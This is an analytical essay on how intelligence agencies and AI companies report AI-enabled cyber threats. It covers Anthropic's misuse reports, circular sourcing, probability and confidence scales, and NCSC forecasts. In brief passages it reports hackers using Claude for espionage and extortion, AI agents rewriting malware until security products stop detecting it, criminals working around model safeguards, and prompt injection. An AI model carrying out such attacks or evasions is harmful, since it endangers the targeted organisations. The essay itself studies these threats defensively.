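Outside researchers mostly criticised what Anthropic's report left out. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. The best incident reports include them, as an article on the University of Melbourne's website, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his followers that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and described techniques that existing products already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to step in.

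Others questioned the company's motives or its story. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Meta was a leading publisher of freely downloadable models, so he was not a neutral critic. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested they wanted the publicity. The hackers may instead have chosen Claude because it did the job better than the alternatives.

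Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, and agreed that the operation was not fully automatic. As evidence of the link to China, he cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and activity during office hours that paused for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose everything.

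Private sharing partly answers Beaumont, since it helps the defenders who receive the indicators, but it does much less to answer Easterly. A victim with a full set of indicators could confirm that hackers had entered its network, but could not work out what share of the attack Claude had performed. Checking that share requires the prompts and outputs, which Anthropic did not publish. The campaign's existence is therefore better supported than the 80 to 90 per cent figure, which is the part people quote most.

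### Later company reports

Anthropic has since published more detail. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers had AI agents watch for security products that detected their malware, then rewrite the malware until it evaded them. The report names the malware and includes indicators of compromise and, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, snippets of malicious code and prompts.

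Microsoft had already described part of the same operation in July 2026, a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel wifi. Its report makes Anthropic's account of the break-ins more credible but does not establish how much of the work AI did.

Anthropic also warned that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to require a skilled team. If that is right, analysts who once took an elaborate attack as a sign of state backing now need other evidence.

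The most dramatic cases of misuse that companies publish are a poor guide to what is common. Anthropic said its 2026 examples were the most notable it had found and "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's October 2025 report included less dramatic cases, such as attackers using its models to build basic malware of low to medium quality.

### The American sourcing rules

US analysts have detailed rules for handling evidence like this. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as Intelligence Community Directive 206 and dating from 2015, covers the types of finished analysis that each agency designates. It calls for three main kinds of information:

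- **Citations.** A numbered endnote must accompany each judgement that depends on a source, and should lead to the "most original source" of the information.
- **Source descriptors.** These are short notes on anything that affects a source's credibility, including its access, motives and possible bias. For the espionage report, one might read: "AI developer with direct access to its own logs, no view of rival models and a commercial interest in cyber defence."
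- **A source summary statement.** This assesses the evidence as a whole. It should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the sources, which ones matter most to the key judgements, and which support or contradict each other. ODNI "strongly encourages" it but does not require it.

In December 2024 the office added a standard, included in FAS's list of directives, for citing public and commercial information. A classified assessment can therefore properly cite a company report.

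The public sees almost none of this, because Directive 206 also tells analysts to remove sourcing information before they publish. They don't remove all of it. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) credits figures on overdoses to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a count of wars to a research institute in Oslo. In the section on AI, analysts state that armies have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting, but they name no conflict or source. The section on cyber threats does not mention AI.

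The American directive does not bind the NCSC, whose 2025 assessment discloses just as little about its evidence. The NCSC names categories of source but no individual item, and refers readers only to its own earlier assessment and security guidance. A reader cannot tell which judgements came from spies, which from companies and which from published research.

### How a company's claim can return as an official finding

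Circular reporting happens when one claim reaches an analyst by several routes and the analyst mistakes it for several independent claims. Judgements about AI are especially prone to it because few organisations can directly observe how attackers use a model.

The clearest public example of the early stages begins with an Anthropic report from August 2025. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) described a cybercriminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to expose it unless they paid. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. In March 2026, Gabbard (2026) described a very similar case in written testimony to the Senate. She wrote that in August 2025 "cyber actors used an AI tool" for data extortion against the same four kinds of victim, but she named neither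 the tool nor her source.

Gabbard's August date also suggests that the most likely source of her example was Anthropic's publication or something based on it. Anthropic published in August but later wrote that it had identified the extortion in June 2025, and an agency with its own record of the attacks would probably have dated them by when they happened. This inference could be wrong, because Anthropic had passed technical details to the authorities, who may have investigated for themselves, and the attacks could have continued into August.

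The extortion example carried more authority in the spoken testimony than in the written version. In the written version, it follows an unattributed prediction that AI will increasingly shape cyber operations. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026) shows that Gabbard introduced the same prediction with "The IC assesses", meaning the intelligence community, and then gave the extortion case as her example. If the inference is right, a company's account of its own customer was supporting an official judgement, and she did not tell the senators so.

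Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) then reported that Gabbard had described a "China-run" operation, though neither she nor Anthropic had linked the extortion to China. The reporter may have confused the extortion with the espionage campaign. An analyst who collected all three accounts might count two or three cases of AI-enabled extortion, one of them Chinese, when there had been only one case.

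Accounts of the espionage campaign also changed as they were repeated. CyberScoop's article opens by reporting that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but about 30 was the number of targets, not of successful break-ins. In a press release, Cognyte (2026), which sells software to investigators, lists the 80 to 90 per cent figure among the key findings of its own threat report, so readers could mistake it for a second measurement.

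The reporting would become circular only if an agency treated these repetitions as independent evidence, or if an AI company cited an official statement as confirmation of a case it had first reported itself. Both are possible, but no public document shows either happening with the extortion or the espionage case. The Russian operation carries a similar risk. Anthropic described its attribution as "consistent with public reporting" that linked the hackers to a known Russian group. An agency that counted Anthropic's attribution and that earlier reporting as separate findings might be counting some of the same evidence twice.

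Readers inside the American agencies ought to be able to see that the testimony, the news story and the company report share a source, because the rule about citing the most original source would make the endnotes for all three lead back to Anthropic. The public version has no endnotes, so its readers can't trace the claims this way.

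## Likelihood and confidence as two kinds of uncertainty

Readers of a public assessment can't trace its judgements to the evidence, so they depend on the analysts to tell them how sure to be. Analysts can give a likelihood, which is the probability that a judgement is true or an event will happen. They can also rate their analytic confidence, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that probability.

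### The British and American scales

PHIA and ODNI each divide the range between impossible and certain into seven named bands. PHIA explains that British analysts use words because a figure such as 55 per cent would look more precise than most of their evidence allows. The UK government credits Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, with developing the first common yardstick in the early 2000s. The American bands come from ODNI's ICD 203, which offers two sets of words for the same percentages and discourages analysts from mixing them.

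| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | About 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
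| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

Gaps of about five percentage points separate the British bands, so an analyst who puts a probability at 8, 52 or 78 per cent has to round it up or down to fit a term. PHIA doesn't explain the gaps, but they probably spare analysts some arguments about whether a probability is 79 or 81 per cent. The oddest gap is in the middle, where no term covers an even chance because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 per cent and "likely" starts at about 55. The American bands meet at their edges, so a 20 per cent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

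Some terms also have different meanings in British and American assessments. "Unlikely" covers a range of about ten percentage points on the British scale and 25 on the American one. "Realistic possibility" has no American equivalent, and its range overlaps both "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". If a British and an American analyst agree that an event has a 42 per cent chance of happening, the British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility" and the American should call it "unlikely". "Likely" carries less risk of confusion, since the two definitions differ only at the top of the range.

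### Kent and the "serious possibility"

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) traces the need for such scales to an estimate he had helped approve at the CIA. In March 1951 the agency's Board of National Estimates judged it a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

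Kent then asked the other board members the same question. Their answers ranged from about 20 to about 80 per cent, though they had all agreed to the same sentence. The Soviet bloc did not invade in 1951, but that doesn't show whose odds were right, since an event with a 65 per cent chance fails to happen about one time in three.

Kent and a fellow board member, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, then decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps, from "almost certain" at about 93 per cent down to "almost certainly not" at about 7 per cent. Some colleagues admired the table and others laughed at it, and Kent gave up on printing it in every estimate. He called his opponents "poets", but he admitted that they had one strong argument, which was that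 many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

Kent's first rule was that analysts must never modify the word "possible". He wanted to keep it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he thought "serious possibility" hinted at odds without committing to any. The British phrase "realistic possibility" breaks this rule. PHIA has assigned it a probability range, which meets Kent's objection for readers who know the range, but other readers have to guess the odds, as the State Department did in 1951.

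Kent also told readers to restate negative judgements as the chance that the event would happen. If analysts called something unlikely, he wrote, they meant that it had about a one in four chance. In May 2025 the NCSC judged it unlikely that anybody would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027. On the British yardstick, this means that the analysts saw a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent that somebody would, which is much less reassuring. Kent warned in a footnote that calling an important event with a 30 per cent chance "unlikely" would give a more negative impression than the analyst intended.

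### How readers interpret the words

David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed how people understood such words at about the time Kent was writing. He found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest. Heuer, the CIA veteran who devised ACH, described a later test in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Twenty-three NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to a series of phrases. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most others.

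Publishing a scale doesn't solve the problem, because readers don't take much notice of it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from the climate panel's reports, which use a similar scale. The volunteers' estimates were too close to 50 per cent, even when they could consult the official table. Their estimates were better when the sentences themselves included the numbers.

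*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle and colleagues, 2019), an online experiment with 924 people, found the same with ODNI's terms. Without any guide, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66 per cent. A link to the full table, or a pop-up when the reader moved the mouse over the term, made little difference. The NCSC shows the yardstick once, near the top of each assessment, and then uses the words without numbers. On this evidence, many of its readers will misjudge the probabilities. Adding the ranges in brackets would be an easy improvement and would reveal no secrets.

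Press coverage of the assessments is similarly loose. The NCSC's analysts wrote in 2025 that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. Tech Monitor reported that the tools would "likely" do so, which is correct in ordinary English but two bands lower on the analysts' probability scale.

Misreadings of this kind can have serious consequences. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. They privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

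Numbers also have drawbacks, which *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested on national security professionals. Decision-makers who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and keener to gather more information than those who received words, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among the weaker forecasters, so numbers may help ministers who read assessments more than the analysts who write them.

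### What bands do to accuracy

Friedman, Baker and colleagues studied how much information analysts lose when they replace a numerical probability with a word. They used data from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The data included 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

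The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 60 per cent scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if the event happens, and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. They then moved every forecast to the midpoint of its verbal band and scored it again. A forecast of 60 per cent became 67.5 per cent, the midpoint of ODNI's "likely" band.

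The average score got worse by only 0.7 per cent with ODNI's seven bands, by 11.8 per cent with three bands and by 31.4 per cent with two. Analysts have three bands if they use "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence as stand-ins for probability. They have two if they say only "we assess", as in Gabbard's "The IC assesses", because readers can then infer only that the analysts think something more likely than not.

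Rounding worsened the scores of the best 2 per cent of forecasters, whom the tournament's organisers called superforecasters, much more. Their scores worsened by 6.1 per cent with ODNI's bands and by 236 per cent with three bands. They often gave forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent and were usually right, and rounding worsens the scores of such forecasts the most. A correct forecast of 99 per cent scores 0.0001. Rounded to 83 per cent, the middle of the top band of three, it scores about 0.028, nearly 280 times worse.

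Friedman and colleagues concluded that analysts should add numbers to their probability words. Their data support this more strongly for superforecasters than for everyone else, whose loss of 0.7 per cent is tiny. But they assumed that readers take each word to mean the middle of its intended band. The experiments on readers show that this rarely happens, so the real loss is probably larger.

It is unclear how far the result applies to AI. The tournament's forecasts looked 76 days ahead on average, while the NCSC's analysts in May 2025 were looking ahead to 2027, and fine distinctions are probably less useful over longer periods. The organisers also had to word every question so that it could later be settled, and most of the NCSC's key judgements would not meet that requirement.

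Some practitioners think even seven bands are too many. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst argued that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that the official scale forces analysts to "split hairs". The analyst proposed four broad bands instead, and recalled debates over "likely" and "very likely" that made no difference to the customer. Of the thousands of assessments the analyst had worked on, only a tiny percentage used ODNI's scale.

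The middle bands of the American scale are 10 to 25 points wide, so the complaint about five-point steps is inaccurate. In the tournament, the average score got worse in every group when the researchers cut seven bands to three, although the writer expected broader bands to make analysts more accurate. The point about use is harder to answer, because a crude scale is more useful than a fine one if analysts ignore the fine one.

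In an email quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers behind the tournament study, accepted that worries about false precision "can be real". But she argued that broad categories throw away information, most of it from the best forecasters. An analyst can also write "60 per cent" and use a statement of analytic confidence to tell the reader that the evidence is thin.

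### What confidence adds

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Anyone who has seen this record can say with high confidence that the probability of heads on the next toss is 50 per cent. Now suppose a stranger produces a second coin, which could be fair, weighted or double-headed. With no reason to suspect one side more than the other, the best estimate is again 50 per cent, but confidence in it should be low.

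For a bet on a single toss, the two estimates are equally useful, but new evidence changes them by different amounts. Suppose each coin lands heads ten times in a row. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace, every degree of bias is assumed to be equally plausible at the start, and the estimated chance of heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. The estimate for the tested coin rises from 50 per cent to 511/1,012, or 50.5 per cent. The estimate for the stranger's coin rises to 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

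This is why PHIA tells readers that confidence can explain "the susceptibility of the judgement to change". A minister who hears "50 per cent, low confidence" has good reason to seek more information before acting, but would gain little by waiting if the same estimate came with high confidence.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low using a standard tool that covers the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Volatility should weigh heavily for AI, where a judgement can be out of date within months even if the sources were excellent. Analytic confidence also covers more than the confidence interval that testers attach to an AI model's score, which reflects only statistical error.

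A National Intelligence University study, based on information up to April 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, found that most American intelligence agencies used the same three confidence levels but disagreed about what the levels measured. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. Two agencies could therefore report different confidence levels even if they had the same evidence and interpreted it the same way.

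The authors also noticed that most products appeared to default to "moderate", though they gave no count. If analysts write "moderate" whatever the evidence, readers learn nothing from the rating. Senior customers had complained that sentences giving both a likelihood and a confidence level were confusing, and ODNI banned the combination in 2015. According to the study, the confusion continued. The authors considered whether the agencies should keep confidence levels with better guidance, rebuild them, replace them or leave things as they are, but did not choose among these options.

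The two scales are not fully independent. In the study's example of two imaginary countries, analysts could reasonably judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. It would make no sense for them to judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty. For the same reason, nobody could put the stranger's coin at 97 per cent heads before seeing it tossed. Readers can therefore infer from "almost certainly" that the analysts thought their evidence was at least decent. They can infer very little about the evidence from "realistic possibility", so the missing confidence ratings matter most for judgements like this, where a probability near the middle may come from years of good data or from almost none.

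### Which public assessments state confidence

The NCSC has twice published an AI assessment with probabilities but no confidence ratings, first in January 2024 with *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* and again in May 2025. In Martin's account of the November 2026 judgement on ransomware, "highly likely" also appears without a confidence rating.

The 2024 assessment also mixes likelihood with size. One of its tables grades uplift, meaning how much better different attackers would do with AI than without it, from "minimal" to "significant". Most entries give a size and no probability, but the entry for highly capable states' malware and exploits is "Realistic possibility of uplift". Readers have to guess whether "uplift" here means any improvement or the second-highest grade on the table's scale, which has the same name.

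Governments have released confidence ratings in other public assessments. In January 2026 the British government published its *National security assessment on global ecosystems*, which uses the same yardstick as the NCSC. Mongabay's *When nature becomes a security risk* (2026) reports that the assessment assigns high confidence to its core judgement that the decline of ecosystems already threatens British security and prosperity.

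In January 2017, American agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. The agencies made this difference public even though the subject was as sensitive as any in the AI assessments. But as Friedman and colleagues point out, the key judgements contained none of the official probability terms, so readers learned how sure the agencies were of their evidence and had to guess at the odds. The NCSC's AI assessments have the opposite fault, because they give probabilities without saying how confident the agency is in them.

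### The six key judgements of May 2025

Most readers of the NCSC's 2025 assessment will have read only its six key judgements. Five of them contain "almost certainly", and the third judgement has two parts with different probabilities. The table shortens the judgements and adds what would have to happen for each to be false.

| Judgement | Term and range | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
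| 1. AI will keep making parts of hacking operations more effective, so threats will grow in frequency and intensity | Almost certainly, 95% or more | AI stops helping attackers, or threats don't grow |
| 2. A divide will open between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that don't | Almost certainly, 95% or more | Nearly all systems keep pace |
| 3a. If defences lag or don't change, critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% | Defences lag, and critical systems are no more vulnerable |
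| 3b. Keeping pace with frontier AI will be critical to resilience for a decade | Almost certainly, 95% or more | Organisations fall far behind for years and come to no harm |
| 4. The spread of AI hacking tools will give more states and groups access to them | Highly likely, 80–90% | The tools spread only among those who already had them |
| 5. Adding AI to British systems gives attackers more to attack | Almost certainly, 95% or more | The new AI adds no weak points |
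| 6. Insufficient security will give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI | Almost certainly, 95% or more | Insufficient security makes no difference |

A judgement is informative to the extent that it changes what the reader already believed. One with a probability of 95 per cent or more can be very informative, as it would have been if the analysts had written that a named state would almost certainly use AI to black out a British city by 2027. Most of the judgements they did make would not change a specialist's beliefs at all.

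The fifth and sixth judgements are close to being true by definition. Any new software gives attackers something more to attack, and security is "insufficient" only if it gives them extra opportunity. The fourth has a similar problem, because tools that proliferate are by definition reaching more people. The real uncertainty is whether the tools will proliferate, which the analysts took for granted. It is odd that the fourth judgement has a lower probability than the others.

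More informative claims appear further down. Beneath the fifth judgement, the analysts wrote that attackers "will almost certainly exploit" the weaknesses that AI systems introduce. This prediction about what people will do could turn out to be wrong. It would have made a better key judgement than the one on the first page.

The first judgement is more informative, but it is hard to tell which part the probability applies to. The prediction that AI would "continue" to help with "elements" of hacking was safe, since the analysts thought AI was already doing so and one element would be enough. A company would want to plan around the claim that threats would become more frequent and more intense. In the body of the text, the analysts judged it only "highly likely" that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods. The wording differs slightly, but a reader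 could reasonably conclude that growth in attacks was 95 per cent likely from the first page and 80 to 90 per cent likely from the body. Neither passage specifies the size of the increase, so a rise of 2 per cent would satisfy both.

The analysts inferred the second judgement from the "remote chance" of everyone having AI defences by 2027. A remote chance is at most about 5 per cent, so the probabilities are consistent, but the conclusion is stronger than the premise. If 98 per cent of organisations had AI defences, access would not be universal, but the more vulnerable 2 per cent would not be "a large proportion". The analysts may have had good reasons to expect a large proportion, but they did not give them.

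Several near-certain judgements are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If five judgements each had a 95 per cent chance of being true and were independent, the chance of all five being true would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The true figure for these five is probably higher, because they all depend on AI continuing to spread and so are far from independent. Even so, a board that treats the whole list as settled is overstating the analysts' certainty.

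In the NCSC's defence, it listed small businesses and sole traders among the intended readers, and they may not know things that are obvious to a security researcher. The list gives them reasons to take security seriously. But a large company deciding how much to spend, and on what, needs the less certain judgements.

### How conditions change a probability

The "realistic possibility" about critical systems is the only figure near the middle of the scale in the key judgements, and it depends on a condition, "Assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". To get the overall probability that critical systems become more vulnerable, a reader also needs to know how likely a lag is, and how likely greater vulnerability would be without one:

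P(more vulnerable) = P(lag) × P(more vulnerable, given a lag) + P(no lag) × P(more vulnerable, given no lag)

The NCSC's published sentence is consistent with different overall probabilities, depending on how likely defences are to lag. This example uses "lag" for both of the NCSC's cases. It assumes that critical systems have a 45 per cent chance of becoming more vulnerable if defences lag, the middle of "realistic possibility", and a 10 per cent chance if defences keep up. If a lag is 90 per cent likely, the overall probability is 41.5 per cent, still a "realistic possibility". If a lag is 50 per cent likely, the overall probability is 27.5 per cent, or "unlikely". If a lag is 20 per cent likely, it is 17 per cent, or "highly unlikely".

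The NCSC did not say how likely a lag was. Its second key judgement suggests that many systems would almost certainly fall behind, but the power grid may be better defended than the average company. Kent complained about this habit in 1964, writing that analysts facing a very hard question would sometimes list a string of "ifs" without estimating their odds and hope that the reader would keep the "ifs" in mind.

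The figure is also puzzling. If defences did not change while attackers almost certainly became more effective, critical systems would seem very likely to become more vulnerable, yet the analysts put the chance at less than half. In the body, the sentence follows a passage about skilled attackers using AI to find zero-days, so the analysts may have meant only vulnerability to that kind of attack. The first page does not give readers this context.

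Some conditions apply to a whole document. In January 2024 the NCSC's analysts assumed that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" over the next two years, and advised keeping that assumption under review. Every probability in that assessment therefore assumes no such breakthrough, and the analysts did not estimate how likely one was. In May 2025 they dropped the assumption and warned instead that "Technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a chance of about 55 to 75 per cent.

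That warning does not affect all the judgements equally. If AI improved faster than the analysts expected, the five "almost certainly" judgements would be even safer, because they all point towards a greater threat, but the judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" would be more likely to be wrong. The analysts could reasonably have had high confidence in the first five and low confidence in the one on automation. Stating that low confidence would have warned readers not to base a two-year plan on that judgement.

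## Estimates and warnings from the UK and the Five Eyes, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the NCSC's analysts expected AI to help attackers mainly by making phishing emails more convincing. By May 2025 they expected the biggest gains to come from finding flaws in software, and in November 2026 the agency forecast that hostile states would be using AI routinely by 2028. In June 2026 the NCSC joined its Five Eyes partners in a public warning that was more urgent than the assessments and much less precise.

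### January 2024: most help for the least skilled

In its first assessment, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, but that some attackers would gain more than others. Its uplift table divided attackers into three groups by skill and an attack into five stages. The least skilled group received the only top grade, for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or access. The NCSC expected AI to give this group no help with lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to the rest of a network, and to give the other two groups only minimal help with it.

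They thought the main obstacle to more advanced uses was data. A model might write malware that slipped past security filters, but only if trained on good examples of working exploits. They saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough malware to train such a model. They also saw a realistic possibility that the need for such data would lessen as better models spread, and the next assessment gave more weight to this view.

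The analysts wrote that AI would offset some of the threat by helping defenders detect attacks and design safer systems, but that more work was needed to understand how much.

The analysts also wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would "indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a poor test, because attacks also increase when a new criminal gang appears or a popular product turns out to be badly flawed. The analysts had predicted that AI would increase attacks, so an increase with any other cause would have seemed to prove them right.

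The most publicised judgement was about ransomware. The analysts wrote that easier access for novices would "likely contribute to the global ransomware threat". The NCSC's press office headlined its announcement "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI", which is a stronger claim, since AI could contribute to a threat that was shrinking for other reasons. Later in 2024, the NCSC's press release *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, which previewed Horne's first major speech, described criminals as using AI to "increase the volume and heighten the impact" of attacks. The phrase comes almost word for word from the January forecast, but the press release dropped "almost certainly" and changed the future tense to the present.

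### May 2025: finding flaws in software

In the second assessment, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the most important development would be AI that helps people find software flaws and write code to exploit them. It also thought AI would highly likely make skilled attackers better at finding zero-days. In 2024 it had mentioned zero-days only once, as something a breakthrough in AI might affect. Phishing, its main concern in 2024, was now one item in a list of things attackers were already doing with AI.

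The analysts also changed their view of how attackers would obtain AI. They still thought that only the most capable states could use its full potential, partly because of the data required, but that most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models and so would not need to train their own. They expected that companies selling hacking tools would almost certainly build AI into their products. Skilled criminals were highly likely to work on getting around the safeguards of existing models and to sell the results as a service.

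In 2025 the analysts also added a key judgement on attacks against AI systems themselves, which they had excluded in 2024. They described techniques such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They saw a risk that developers would put a quick release ahead of security, but gave no probability for this.

### November 2026: routine use by states

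The third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. The NCSC also published judgements about the same period in its Annual Review 2026, titled *The State of the Cyber Nation*, and in Horne's speeches.

According to Constantin, the agency judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028 to pursue their geopolitical goals. It was "almost certain" that AI would act as a "force multiplier", letting the same people do more. The 2025 assessment had not named any countries. The analysts had already written in 2024 that attackers of every type were using AI, so the important word in the new forecast is "routinely". The agency did not define it, which makes the forecast harder to check.

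Horne had released one judgement early, at RUSI in June. It was the forecast about known flaws in old technology, and Computer Weekly's account shows that he meant attacks across critical national infrastructure.

Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* lists activities that the NCSC thought AI was highly likely to make more efficient and larger in scale, including ransomware, the exploitation of software flaws and social engineering. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that the agency also said AI in critical infrastructure had already given attackers more targets, from airports and hospitals to military networks.

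Much of the Annual Review is about attacks that need no AI. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks used familiar methods. In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through a flaw in an application exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. These figures do not show how often the attackers used AI.

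### What changed between the assessments

The 2026 column in this table draws on the Annual Review and Horne's speeches.

| Question | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of attacks | Almost certain to increase | Almost certain to increase (key judgements); highly likely (body) | Highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations |
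| Zero-day discovery | No separate forecast; AI likely to help with research into flaws in general | Highly likely to improve for skilled attackers | Flaws "can now be discovered and exploited" at enormous scale (Horne, no probability) |
| Full automation | No separate forecast; advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | Unlikely by 2027 for advanced attacks | No forecast in the accounts by Martin or The Straits Times |
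| Who benefits | States best placed for advanced uses; novices gain most in phishing | States gain most; others adapt available models | China, Russia and others highly likely to use AI routinely; China best placed against infrastructure |
| Defence | AI will offset some of the threat | A divide between those who keep pace and those who don't | Defenders keep a "structural advantage" if they invest |

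The assessments changed most on AI's ability to find software flaws. In 2024 the analysts expected AI to make existing research into flaws somewhat more efficient, mainly for people already good at it. By November 2026 Horne was describing large-scale discovery of flaws as already possible.

The formal probability of more attacks fell from "almost certain" in 2024 to "highly likely" in the body of the 2025 assessment, and the NCSC used "highly likely" again in 2026 for speed, scale and efficiency. Meanwhile Horne's language grew more dramatic, and in November he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. "Real prospect" is not a yardstick term, but it sounds like "realistic possibility". If that is what he meant, the NCSC thought the unprecedented rise was slightly less likely than not.

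A forecast can be less probable without being weaker. In 2025 the analysts wrote that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. In June 2026 Horne said attackers were "likely" to use this ability at scale across critical infrastructure, which is a much more useful forecast for the operator of a power station. Attackers must have the ability before they can use it at scale, so his forecast could not be more probable than the earlier one over the same period.

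By 2025, the analysts had dropped the 2024 grid that graded each group of attackers, the theory about states' malware collections and the sign to watch for. It is less clear whether they also dropped the forecast of full automation. The forecast is absent from two news reports, but the analysts may only have given it less prominence than ransomware.

In both 2024 and 2025 the analysts expected the threat to come from better versions of existing techniques. Horne took the same view in November 2026, when he told his audience that the danger came from flaws organisations had tolerated for too long, not from AI having "invented new ways to attack us".

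The agency's view of defence became more hopeful after 2025. Martin quotes the Annual Review's argument that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The agency added that this advantage was "not a given". The argument works well for a bank that controls its own network, but less well for a hospital that depends on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. The agency expected attackers to exploit old equipment of this kind.

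The NCSC also has an interest in this argument because it is building its own AI defences. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks. Another £70 million will go to a centre that uses AI to look for flaws across infrastructure and the economy. There is some evidence that the approach works. Project DROMOS, a four-week trial of frontier AI on government networks, grew into a longer programme and found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. Somebody still has to fix these problems, and organisations have tended to delay such work.

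### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, six officials from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed a three-page statement addressed to business and government leaders. Two were American, from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The six officials wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

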